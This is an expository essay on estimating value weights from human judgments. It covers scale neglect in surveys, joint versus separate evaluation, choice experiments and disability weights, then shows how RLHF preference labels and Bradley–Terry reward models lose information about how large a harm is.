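For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, because one possible planner produces the behavior whatever the person wants. So even an observer who knew what someone would do in every possible situation couldn't rule out any reward function.

In the bird survey, suppose the value a person places on saving $q$ birds is proportional to $q^c$, and the person's offer is proportional to that value raised to the power $d$. The offer is then proportional to $q^{cd}$, so only the product $cd$ can be estimated from the data. A product of 0.02 fits someone who cares very little about additional birds and reports this accurately ($c=0.02$, $d=1$). It fits equally well someone who values every bird equally but compresses that value enormously when converting it to dollars ($c=1$, $d=0.02$). It even fits someone who prefers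 to save fewer birds but offers less money for outcomes they value more ($c=-1$, $d=-0.02$).

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help. The simplest ones include that the person wants exactly what they do at every moment, that they want nothing, and that they always do the opposite of what they want. Any realistic explanation is also about as simple as its mirror image, in which the wants and the planner are both reversed.

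A realistic account of human biases is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. But the basic ambiguity doesn't depend on that claim or that assumption.

The observer therefore needs what they call a normative assumption, which is a claim about what people want or how they reason that observation alone can't establish. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree about them, which is why they can usually recognize each other's mistakes. The three tests also depend on them. If a respondent ignores the number of birds in one question but considers it in another, treating the more careful answer as the better guide to the person's values is a very reasonable assumption, but the two answers alone can't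 establish it.

Evidence about how people reach a decision can help, if the analyst makes an assumption about what it means. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and believe that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confident play that his hand is better. She calls either way, but knowing whether she worked out the odds from the cards or studied Bob's manner would help show which she wanted. Similarly, if a respondent can't remember how many birds the question mentioned, most people would agree that the answer doesn't express a view about the number.

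Sometimes the assumption is built into the statistical model. In a choice experiment, people choose among packages that differ in several features and in cost. Four of the ten environmental choice experiments that Dugstad and colleagues reviewed used only models that fix the scope elasticity at 1, whatever people choose, so they couldn't detect scale neglect. In their own survey on renewable energy in Norway, they used more flexible models and found elasticities between 0.13 and 0.58.

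An analyst could openly assume that every bird counts equally. This assumes much less than an outside normalization does, since people can still decide how many birds are worth one injury. It implies that the offers of $80 and $88 in the bird survey can't both reflect the value of the birds, but it gives no reason to prefer either offer.

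## Do side-by-side comparisons recover the scale?

If the offers of $80 and $88 can't both reflect what birds are worth, an interviewer can ask for a new judgment in which the numbers are easier to interpret. Each person in the bird survey saw only one number of birds, which psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, people judge cases side by side, which makes it hard to overlook that one number is a hundred times the other, though they may still not give the difference its proper weight.

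### Numbers that are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

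Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that a feature has little influence in separate evaluation if people can't tell whether a given amount of it is good or bad. Even if they understand the number, they don't know the usual, best or worst amount, and a side-by-side comparison partly makes up for this.

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, tested the idea on 294 students. Each student was given one foreign applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam and rated the applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10. The students differed in what they knew about the exam.

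| Information about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

The same 300 points raised the rating by 0.7 when students knew nothing about the exam and by 5.3 when they knew the range of scores. So people can respond strongly to a number they see alone if they have something to compare it with. But Hsee and colleagues expect two scores to seem further apart when the whole range is narrow, so an interviewer who supplies a range to correct scale neglect also influences how strongly people respond to a given difference.

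Hsee and colleagues explain the bird survey the same way, saying that respondents had no idea whether 2,000 or 200,000 was a large number of dead birds. They predict a stronger response from people who see all three numbers, and internal scope tests usually find one. The explanation is plausible, since the questionnaire's vague percentages may not have helped respondents much.

When a percentage is easy to judge, people can even overlook the number it represents. Hsee and colleagues imagine one program that saves 20% of the 50,000 endangered birds in a forest and another that saves 80% of 5,000. The first saves 10,000 birds and the second 4,000, but the researchers expect people who see one program at a time to favor the second, because 80% sounds like a lot. Baron found that this preference for high percentages was weaker when people compared the options directly.

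Joint evaluation can mislead people too. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, arguing that full information doesn't guarantee a rational judgment, because the feature that stands out in a comparison may not matter much. The dictionary with 20,000 entries may usually be the worse one to own, since finding a word takes longer. Hsee and colleagues similarly note that a buyer in a shop may choose an ugly pair of loudspeakers because it sounds slightly better than another pair, but at home the buyer has nothing to compare the sound with and the speakers are still ugly.

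This objection is weaker for birds and injuries. People buy speakers to enjoy them at home, so it matters that they don't notice the difference in sound there, but a bird that survives benefits whether or not the person who paid for its rescue compared saving 2,000 birds with saving 200,000.

### Comparing different kinds of harm

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues asked 1,035 Texans eligible for jury service to judge one lawsuit alone, and then a second in comparison with the first. One suit in each pair involved a physical injury, such as when a child went to hospital after a safety cap failed, and the other involved a financial loss, such as when a leasing agency bought repainted cars as new. The defendant was always a large company with annual profits of around $150 million.

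The median punitive award for an injury was $1 million when people judged the case alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. Awards for financial losses did not change significantly. People also offered more money for a cause such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers when they compared it with an environmental cause.

Sunstein and colleagues' explanation is that people who see a single case compare it with others in its category, an injury with other injuries and a fraud with other frauds. This doesn't distort the ranking within a category, because a severe burn looks worse than a sprained ankle whether people see them together or apart. But a moderate injury and an outrageous fraud can receive similar awards, even though the same people would punish the injury more if they saw both.

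When a highway board rates injuries and deer separately, a 50 for injuries may mean "bad, as injuries go" and a 50 for deer "bad, as losses of wildlife go". The ratings would then leave out most of the difference in importance between people and deer, which the board needs to set its value weights. Rating the two side by side recovers some of that difference.

The experiment did not vary the number of people harmed, so it is evidence that comparison restores differences between categories, but not that it restores sensitivity to scale. It also doesn't establish that $2.25 million is the right amount. Sunstein and colleagues reject the idea of showing juries cases from other categories because any small selection would be arbitrary and a category could be chosen to push awards up or down. An interviewer could push a value weight up or down in the same way by choosing the comparison case.

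### Matching questions

Because a matching question asks for a quantity instead of a reaction, it can remove one form of scale neglect completely. Suppose again that a person values $q$ units of a good at $v\,q^c$, and compresses that value by raising it to a power $d$ when turning it into points or dollars. To answer a matching question about injuries ($I$) and birds ($B$), the person looks for quantities of equal value:

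$$v_I\,q_I^{\,c}=v_B\,q_B^{\,c}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{q_B}{q_I}=\left(\frac{v_I}{v_B}\right)^{1/c}$$

The compression $d$ no longer appears. If $c$ is 1, the person values every bird equally, and their ratings were flat only because of how they expressed that value. The answer then gives the correct value weight whatever quantity the interviewer starts from.

If the feeling itself barely grows with the number of birds, matching doesn't help. With $c=0.02$, the exponent $1/c$ is 50. Someone who feels 10% more strongly about one injury than about one bird would demand about 117 birds per injury, and someone who feels 20% more strongly would demand about 9,100. No one could give such answers reliably. People would probably ignore the feeling and look for a number that sounds reasonable.

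An interviewer can check for this by asking again with ten times as many injuries. Someone who gives every injury the same value, and every deer the same value, should answer with ten times as many deer. If the respondent says 500 deer for 5 injuries and 500 again for 50, scale neglect now affects the matched quantity instead of the reaction, but it is at least easy to see.

Matching and choosing can also produce different weights from the same comparison. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic published in 1988, in which people considered two candidates for an engineering job. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and Candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people chose A. Others saw the same candidates with one score missing and matched them by filling in the score that would make them equally attractive. Their answers typically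 implied that B was better. Tversky and his coauthors concluded that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they match. Both groups saw the candidates side by side, so the difference came from the form of the question.

People who must come up with a number are also easily influenced by any number they have just heard. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes visitors to a San Francisco museum who said what they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds from oil spills. This is a matching question with money as the second good. The average offer was $64 when the interviewer suggested no amount, $20 when the interviewer first asked whether people would pay $5, and $143 when the interviewer first asked about $400. Sunstein and colleagues report a similar problem in court, where the plaintiff's demand strongly affects punitive awards because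 jurors have few other figures to start from.

The interviewer can still change a weight substantially, now through the starting number in the prompt rather than the quantity in the case. Suppose a board member would say 500 deer unprompted, but moves only halfway there, measured in ratios, from whatever number the interviewer mentions. After "Would 50 deer be enough?" the answer is about 158, or 32 deer per injury. After "Would 5,000?" it is about 1,580, or 316 deer per injury.

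### Choice experiments and the straight line

Choice experiments ask people to choose between options instead of asking them for a number. Dugstad and colleagues ran theirs in April 2019, while Norway's government was preparing a controversial plan for wind power. Each respondent saw eight cards, and each card offered the status quo and two expansions of renewable energy. The options varied in the amount of new energy, the number of new turbines (0, 600, 1,200 or 3,000), the region, the type of landscape and the change in the household's electricity bill. If people accept a higher bill to avoid turbines, the analyst can estimate what avoiding them is worth to those people.

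That estimate depends on the shape of the value function the analyst fits. The simplest is a straight line. If $q$ is the number of turbines avoided and $F$ is the extra cost,

$$V=\beta q-\gamma F$$

The most a household would pay is the $F$ that brings $V$ back to zero, which is $(\beta/\gamma)q$. Doubling $q$ doubles this amount, so the elasticity is 1 whatever values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ people's choices produce.

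Dugstad and colleagues fitted two models to 6,568 choices. One was a straight line, and the other estimated a separate value for each number of turbines. The table gives the results in kroner per household per month.

| Turbines avoided | Straight line | Separate value for each number |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 41 | 256 |
| 1,200 | 82 | 362 |
| 3,000 | 205 | 373 |

The separate values fit the choices better. They imply that people would pay about 0.43 kroner per turbine to avoid 600 turbines and 0.12 kroner per turbine to avoid 3,000. The straight line gives about 0.07 kroner for every turbine, which undervalues the smallest expansion by a factor of six. An official who relied on the straight line would see values proportional to the number of turbines, but only because the analyst had assumed that they were.

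Many earlier choice experiments have this problem. Data from a 1998 experiment on caribou conservation give an elasticity of 1 when fitted with a straight line but 0.68 when fitted with a curve. Dugstad and colleagues also reviewed 22 choice experiments on wind power. Many fitted straight lines to some of their quantities, and none of the 22 discussed whether people had responded to scale. In environmental studies with more flexible models, most elasticities are below 1, ranging from 0.23 for young fish in a kelp forest to 0.94 for the area of forest restored. One study of forest loss found an elasticity above 1, which suggests that people found each further loss worse than the last.

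Some of the weak response in the Norwegian survey may be sensible, because a person who cares about untouched landscape may mind the first turbines most. But the wording also mattered. Half the respondents saw cards that counted production sites of 30 turbines each instead of individual turbines. People would pay 226 kroner more to avoid 3,000 turbines than to avoid 600, but only 95 kroner more when the same amounts were described as 100 sites and 20 sites. Dugstad and colleagues suggest that the word "turbines" brings environmental damage to mind more strongly.

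### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people around the world lose to each disease and injury, tries to derive weights from comparisons. It gives each condition a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A year with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as much as losing a fifth of a year of life.

For the 2010 edition, Joshua Salomon and colleagues surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Most questions described two people with different health problems and asked which person was healthier. Respondents never had to give a number, so the researchers inferred the distances between 220 conditions from how much people agreed. If 90% of respondents think one person is healthier than another, the model puts the two conditions about five times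 as far apart as it would if only 60% thought so.

This produces a scale with no fixed zero or unit. To anchor it, the researchers asked some of the online respondents to compare a program that prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly with one that prevented a larger number of people, between 1,500 and 10,000, from getting a lifelong condition that doesn't kill. If respondents are evenly split at 5,000, the condition's weight is 1,000/5,000, or 0.2.

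The design lets people compare the quantities directly and limits the difficult numerical judgment to a small part of the survey. The simpler comparisons gave similar results in most places, with each survey's results correlating at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. But a correlation doesn't depend on the unit, so this agreement is no evidence that the anchor is right. If people paid little attention to whether the second program helped 2,000 people or 10,000, the same condition could seem to deserve a weight of 0.5 or 0.1, depending on which number they saw.

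Mild conditions are the most exposed to this problem. The largest number offered was 10,000, where an even split corresponds to a weight of 0.1, but 58 of the 220 final weights were below 0.05. Those weights depend heavily on the statistical model, because no question offered an exchange at rates that low.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Players chose which of two groups the car should kill. The groups could differ in nine ways, including species, age, sex, social status and number. In 2018, Awad and colleagues published the results, which covered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

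The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Number clearly matters when people see both groups at once. But each group had at most five members, so players could take in both numbers at a glance.

These results are also not value weights. Awad and colleagues measured how much each attribute raised the probability that players would spare a group. For example, the probability was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. That figure covers the whole difference between young and old, while the effect of number covers one to four additional lives. An analyst would need choices between different numbers of children and older people to find out how many older people count as much as one child. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the effect of more lives would level off even among players who valued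 every life equally.

### Lives and cash in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, has to compare programs that save lives with programs that give money to poor families. It calls its value weights "moral weights" and at first took them from its own staff. In 2019 it paid the research organization IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people in poor communities in Ghana and Kenya.

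*Lessons from applying value of statistical life and alternate methods*, which reports similar research in the same two countries, describes two types of question. The first is a standard survey question about what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. The second is a policy choice experiment, in which people divide public resources between cash transfers and life-saving programs. Answers to the second don't depend on how much money respondents have or how well they understand small probabilities, and respondents can consider effects on others. The number of cash transfers at which a person stops choosing the life-saving program gives that person's weight.

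GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reported that respondents placed a higher value on saving lives, relative to reducing poverty, than GiveWell had. They also valued preventing the deaths of children under five more than preventing the deaths of older people. GiveWell then raised the value it placed on saving lives.

But many people never switched to cash, however many families would receive it. In 2025, IDinsight tried again in Kenya. To get more realistic answers, interviewers had people explain the question back to them, gave them time to think and asked how certain they were. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the answers were no more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of respondents said no number of additional cash recipients would outweigh one more child's life. Nearly everyone refused to switch to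 cash when the alternative was access to family planning for a young woman.

IDinsight suggests that people who would never switch may have a deep moral conviction or may be rejecting the premise of the question. In the first case, their weight on a child's life is effectively infinite, but in the second, they haven't stated a weight. Suppose three respondents would switch at 20, 60 and 200 transfers and a fourth would never switch. The median is 130 if the analyst counts the fourth person and 60 if the analyst leaves them out. Counting them also makes the mean infinite.

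GiveWell later wrote that it did not believe the survey's results represented a true, credible set of preferences. That seems fair for the exact numbers, but the refusals look more robust, since a similar pattern appeared twice, six years apart.

### The same comparison on another day

Individual answers are less stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and how much they used to drink. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people wouldn't recognize them.

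On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when some features favored one patient and some favored the other. But these harder pairs reveal the most about value weights, because almost any weights would give the same answer to an easy pair.

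Random wavering need not spoil a weight if there are enough answers. Keswani and colleagues use a model in which the odds of choosing patient $A$ over patient $B$ depend on the differences between them:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\sum_F\beta_F\,(A_F-B_F)$$

Here $\beta_F$ is the importance of one unit of feature $F$. Dividing the $\beta$ for a dependent child by the $\beta$ for a year of life gives the number of years that count as much as one child. If a participant simply becomes more careless, every $\beta$ shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But this model is also linear, so it assumes that ten extra years of life count ten times as much as one.

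Carelessness was only part of the explanation. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, and the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, which changes the weights themselves. That might reflect a considered view about what matters or a wish to finish quickly. They argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the two can't be distinguished from the choices alone. Developers who train models on pairwise judgments, as in RLHF, face the same uncertainty.

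### From one pair to other quantities

A board member who chooses to prevent 5 injuries rather than save 400 deer has accepted a particular exchange. This is an advantage over dividing one separate rating by another, which can produce an exchange rate that nobody has considered. But the choice covers only those amounts, so the interviewer still has to ask about 500 injuries and 40,000 deer. If the member values preventing one injury as much as saving about 100 deer in both cases, there is good reason to use a constant weight. If the rate falls to 30 deer per injury in the larger case, perhaps because 40,000 deer is the whole regional herd, no single weight describes the member's values.

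Few of these exercises tested a wide range of quantities. The Norwegian cards went from 600 turbines to 3,000, a fivefold increase. The disability survey's anchoring questions covered less than a sevenfold range, and the Moral Machine stopped at five lives. The bird survey, where separate evaluation failed badly, covered a hundredfold range. IDinsight did offer some respondents extreme numbers of cash transfers, and a substantial share still chose to save one additional life.

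## What do human labels for training AI record about magnitude?

AI developers also depend on pairwise judgments, but their annotators compare texts instead of numbers of deer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two answers from a language model and picks the better one. The label records which answer won, but not whether the losing answer contained an awkward sentence or advice that could kill someone, or how many people might follow that advice. Developers still turn these labels into numbers and add them up across prompts, so the numbers serve as value weights.

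### From a label to a reward

The first step is to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a number. Most developers assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, which Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, describe as the standard approach. If two answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

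$$P=\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward should win 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95%. The developer looks for the rewards that make the collected labels most probable, then trains the language model to give answers with a high average reward while keeping it close to the original model.

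The size of a gap matters because training can't improve every answer at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. The model improved overall but got worse on 27% of the examples. Training gave up quality on some prompts to gain it on others, and the implied rewards determined how much loss was acceptable for a given gain.

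*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) recounts how RLHF borrowed its optimization methods from control theory, where a reward can have a natural unit, such as the energy a machine uses. An answer to a question has no natural unit, so the reward model's unit has to come from the labels.

### What an 80% majority means

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one answer to another. The odds are 4 to 1, so the reward gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The gap depends only on the percentage, so it is the same whether the rejected answer has a clumsy phrase or recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. A training step that fixes three clumsy phrases therefore gains 4.16 points of reward, while one that fixes two dangerous doses gains only 2.77.

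An 80% majority is realistic. With that split, two annotators picked at random agree 68% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 63% agreement among Anthropic's annotators and 76% among annotators whom OpenAI had selected for agreeing with each other.

One could argue that the gap measures importance. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) calls it reasonable that a larger difference in value makes a person more likely to choose the better option, and treats the difference as the intensity of the preference. This would work if people's judgments were about equally noisy in every comparison, because noise would then reverse a large difference less often than a small one.

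But some differences are much easier to judge than others, whatever their importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake in an answer with correcting dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign the two corrections about the same value.

Even if agreement did rise with importance, it would soon run out of room.

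| Annotators who prefer the better answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 |

For the dangerous dose to count 100 times as much as the clumsy phrase, its gap would have to be about 139. At that gap, only about one annotator in $10^{60}$ would prefer the dangerous answer.

Datasets usually contain only one label for each pair of answers, so the reward model has to use similar pairs to estimate what percentage of labelers would prefer each answer. The gap between its scores for the two answers then reflects how predictable the winner is from the text, which is an even worse measure of how much is at stake.

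### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best model from labels that record only which answer is better. For example, two models might differ on two prompts, with the first giving better medical advice on one and the second spelling better on the other. One developer cares more about the medicine and another cares more about the spelling, but they agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce identical labels. Any training method must therefore choose the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model. The highway board also needed a value weight because knowing which outcome is better doesn't show how much better it is.

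The proof treats labels as free of noise, but real annotators disagree. The Bradley–Terry model uses that disagreement to infer how strong their preferences are. This inference depends on the assumption about equal shakiness, which the spelling example makes hard to accept.

Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five people gave such amounts for over 25,000 pairs of answers, and reported that each pair took them roughly 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary label. If $w_i$ is the amount for pair $i$, the reward model minimizes

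$$\sum_i\bigl([r(\text{better}_i)-r(\text{worse}_i)]-w_i\bigr)^2$$

Armstrong's later method for combining partial preferences also treats each judgment as a target distance, but its distances come from a direct question about strength.

In one experiment, annotators said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on money amounts favored the annotator's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary labels. In the 48 of 401 cases where the two methods picked different models, training on money amounts favored the annotator's preferred model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for ordinary labels.

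The gains were smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a full chatbot on their data. It ranked the preferred answer first about as often as a chatbot trained on ordinary labels (51.6% against 51.1%). When they weighted each pair by the money at stake, the gap was wider, at 56.7% against 52.8%. The new chatbot did worse on pairs that differed only in style, but it won 5.9% of its contests against GPT-4 on a standard test, compared with 3.8% for the chatbot trained on ordinary labels. This is roughly what we would hope to see if training had shifted effort from minor improvements to major ones, although both chatbots were small and lost nearly all of their contests with GPT-4.

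### Would scale neglect spoil the money amounts?

Whitfill and Slocum chose money because 5 dollars is worth five times as much as 1 dollar. But annotators would also have to offer five times as much to prevent five times as much harm, and the bird survey shows that using dollars doesn't ensure this.

Suppose an annotator would pay $5 to correct a dangerous dose in an answer about one patient, and $5.50 to correct the same dose in a hospital protocol for 100 patients. A reward model trained on these amounts would learn to value the second correction at 1.1 times the first. The elasticity is 0.02, the same as in the bird survey.

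Comparing two answers side by side does little to stop annotators from ignoring scale, because this joint evaluation covers the answers and leaves the quantities to be evaluated separately. The prompt usually determines how many people are affected, and both answers respond to the same prompt. An annotator may see a safe protocol next to a dangerous one, but doesn't see a protocol for 100 patients next to a question about one patient.

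Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, because some people name larger sums than others. In the formula from the punitive-damages example, $R=m_j\,a\,q^b$, this adjusts for the personal constant $m_j$ but leaves the exponent $b$ unchanged. It is also an outside normalization, based on the assumption that everyone's judgments should have the same spread. If one annotator got mostly medical prompts and had a standard deviation of $10, while another got mostly trivia and had a standard deviation of $2, a $20 correction would count as 2 from the first and 10 from the second. Random assignment of thousands of prompts would make such a large imbalance unlikely.

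None of the experiments could have revealed scale neglect, because none varied the number of people affected. The first used the annotators' own overall preference as the right answer, and an annotator who ignores numbers in single prompts may also ignore them when comparing whole models. The data do show that people can separate serious failures from small ones, but those failures differed in kind, not in the number of people affected. A pair comparing a full explanation of data structures with an error message had a value of 6.34, while a pair comparing a slightly more formal definition of the nuclear family with a chattier one had a value of 0.13.

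For some of the data, Whitfill and Slocum gave a reference improvement the value 1 and had annotators value other improvements relative to it. This resembles the NOAA panel's idea of comparing new oil spills with a few standard ones. Unlike the ordinary money question, this method makes annotators think about more than one prompt at a time.

### Strong preferences held by a few

Losing the strength of a preference also causes trouble when annotators disagree with each other. Suppose six out of ten users would gain 0.2 units of utility from answer A, and the other four would gain 0.8 from answer B. B does more good in total, 3.2 units against 1.2. Now let each user choose by the Bradley–Terry model, with choices that respond fairly sharply to utility:

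$$P=\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[u_1-u_2]\bigr),\qquad \beta=10$$

The six users choose A 88% of the time and the other four almost never do, so A wins 53% of all choices and gets the higher reward. The four users' stronger feelings make their choices more reliable, but once a choice is nearly certain, feeling more strongly adds almost nothing.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. They define distortion as the best average utility any permitted model could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case. For RLHF and DPO, distortion can be at least about $\beta$, so with $\beta=10$ users might get only a tenth of the utility that was possible. Nash learning, which looks for a model that no rival would beat in head-to-head votes, guarantees a distortion of at most about $\beta/2$, and no method that learns from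 such comparisons can guarantee better. When developers also limit how far training may move the model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or without limit, depending on how they choose the pairs of answers.

These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller. *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves the exact distortion of RLHF as an open problem, partly because solving it requires reasoning about the sizes of rewards as well as their order.

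Procaccia and colleagues prove something similar with two annotators and two answers. Suppose one annotator is indifferent and the other prefers the first answer by 10 units. The first answer wins 75% of the time. If the second annotator preferred it by 100 units, it would still win 75% of the time, although the average preference would rise from 5 to 50. More labels wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the percentages are the same.

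They also show that rewards depend on which answers the developer includes. The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A's average is 60% and B's is 57.5%, so A comes first. If the developer adds a near copy of C, B's average rises to 63% and B comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This is another way the choice of cases affects the weights, and it is likely with language models because they often produce several similar answers. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble each other, which corrects for the duplication but doesn't recover how strongly anyone prefers an answer.

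### Differences that annotators miss

An 80% majority can also occur when the difference is large but some people don't notice it. If 60% of annotators spot the dangerous dose and reject it, and the other 40% guess, the safe answer wins 80% of the time. The reward gap is 1.39 again, even if everyone who saw the danger thought it was extremely serious.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds this into the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of choosing one answer over another become

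$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is now how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is any habit that affects the choice, such as a preference for familiar formats. A result near 50% may mean the answers are almost equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to see. Xing argues that the second case is the dangerous one because it includes answers that are fluent but subtly misleading.

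Even when $\eta$ is 0, the labels determine only the product $\beta\Delta$. A value of 1.39 could come from either a small difference that everyone notices or a huge difference that hardly anyone notices. The offers in the bird survey were ambiguous in the same way. More labels make the estimate of the product more precise, but they don't separate $\beta$ from $\Delta$.

Uneven attention can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose the true values of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and that the difference between B and C is easy to see while the other differences are subtle. With suitable levels of attention, annotators prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C 52.5% and B to C 62%. The majority is correct for every pair, but B has a higher average win rate than A, so the fitted rewards put B above A. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from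 two models, and found circular patterns too strong to be chance. A single score per model cannot represent such patterns, though uneven attention is only one possible cause.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes statistical models that give each annotator a separate reliability parameter. These models correct for a careless annotator but not for a flaw that careful annotators also tend to miss.

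Another approach is to time people. In a study of perceptual comparisons that Xing reanalyzed, response times contained information about the size of a difference, which single labels did not. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses signals of this kind to estimate the strength of preferences without asking annotators extra questions. This could improve the estimates, but people also reject an obvious spelling mistake quickly, so speed can easily reflect how clear a difference is rather than how much it matters.

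### Steps, severity ratings and points

Some developers ask annotators whether the preferred answer is significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. These labels are ordered, but they don't specify how far apart the steps are, so developers often choose a number for each step, which the training uses as a margin between the two rewards. The developer then decides whether "significantly better" counts three times or thirty times as much as "slightly better". Developers can instead estimate the spacing from the labels, but the scale still has only one top step. An annotator who uses it when the other answer gives a dangerous dose has no stronger label for when the dangerous dose is in a protocol for 100 patients.

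Ratings of intensity seem to give models more useful information than yes-or-no labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Models trained on five-point ratings of toxicity reduced it about 22% more than models trained on the same ratings collapsed to yes or no. This result concerns toxic wording, so it doesn't show whether finer ratings would also capture numbers of victims.

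People who rate severity can agree about which harms are worse but use the numbers differently, a problem that Kahneman and his colleagues also found with punitive damages. In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated prompts that might lead to harm against disabled people. They ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4.

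*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people rate AI harms. In the study, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about how to traffic children across borders. People gave higher ratings to prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to prompts involving psychological or social harm. The analysis included features for the kind of action, the kind of effect and the values at stake, but not for the number of people harmed.

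The anchors cap the ratings. If trafficking children is rated 100, poisoning a city's water supply can be rated no higher. The scale works for deciding which requests look suspicious, which is close to what Li and colleagues wanted, but dividing the ratings by the number of victims would produce meaningless weights.

Other labels divide harm into parts. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) lists the groups that a request could hurt and describes the likelihood, severity and immediacy of each harm. Human annotators then judge whether those descriptions are reasonable. This is a better starting point than a single rating, because an analyst could multiply likelihood by severity and by the size of each group. But that requires the number of people in each group and a severity scale with equal spacing and a true zero, and "low", "medium" and "high" don't form such a scale.

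A rubric assigns points to features of an answer. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria written by physicians, each worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer might gain 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose 2 for using jargon. These points are value weights chosen by people with relevant knowledge, but no criterion can count for more than ten times as much as a one-point criterion, however many lives it concerns.

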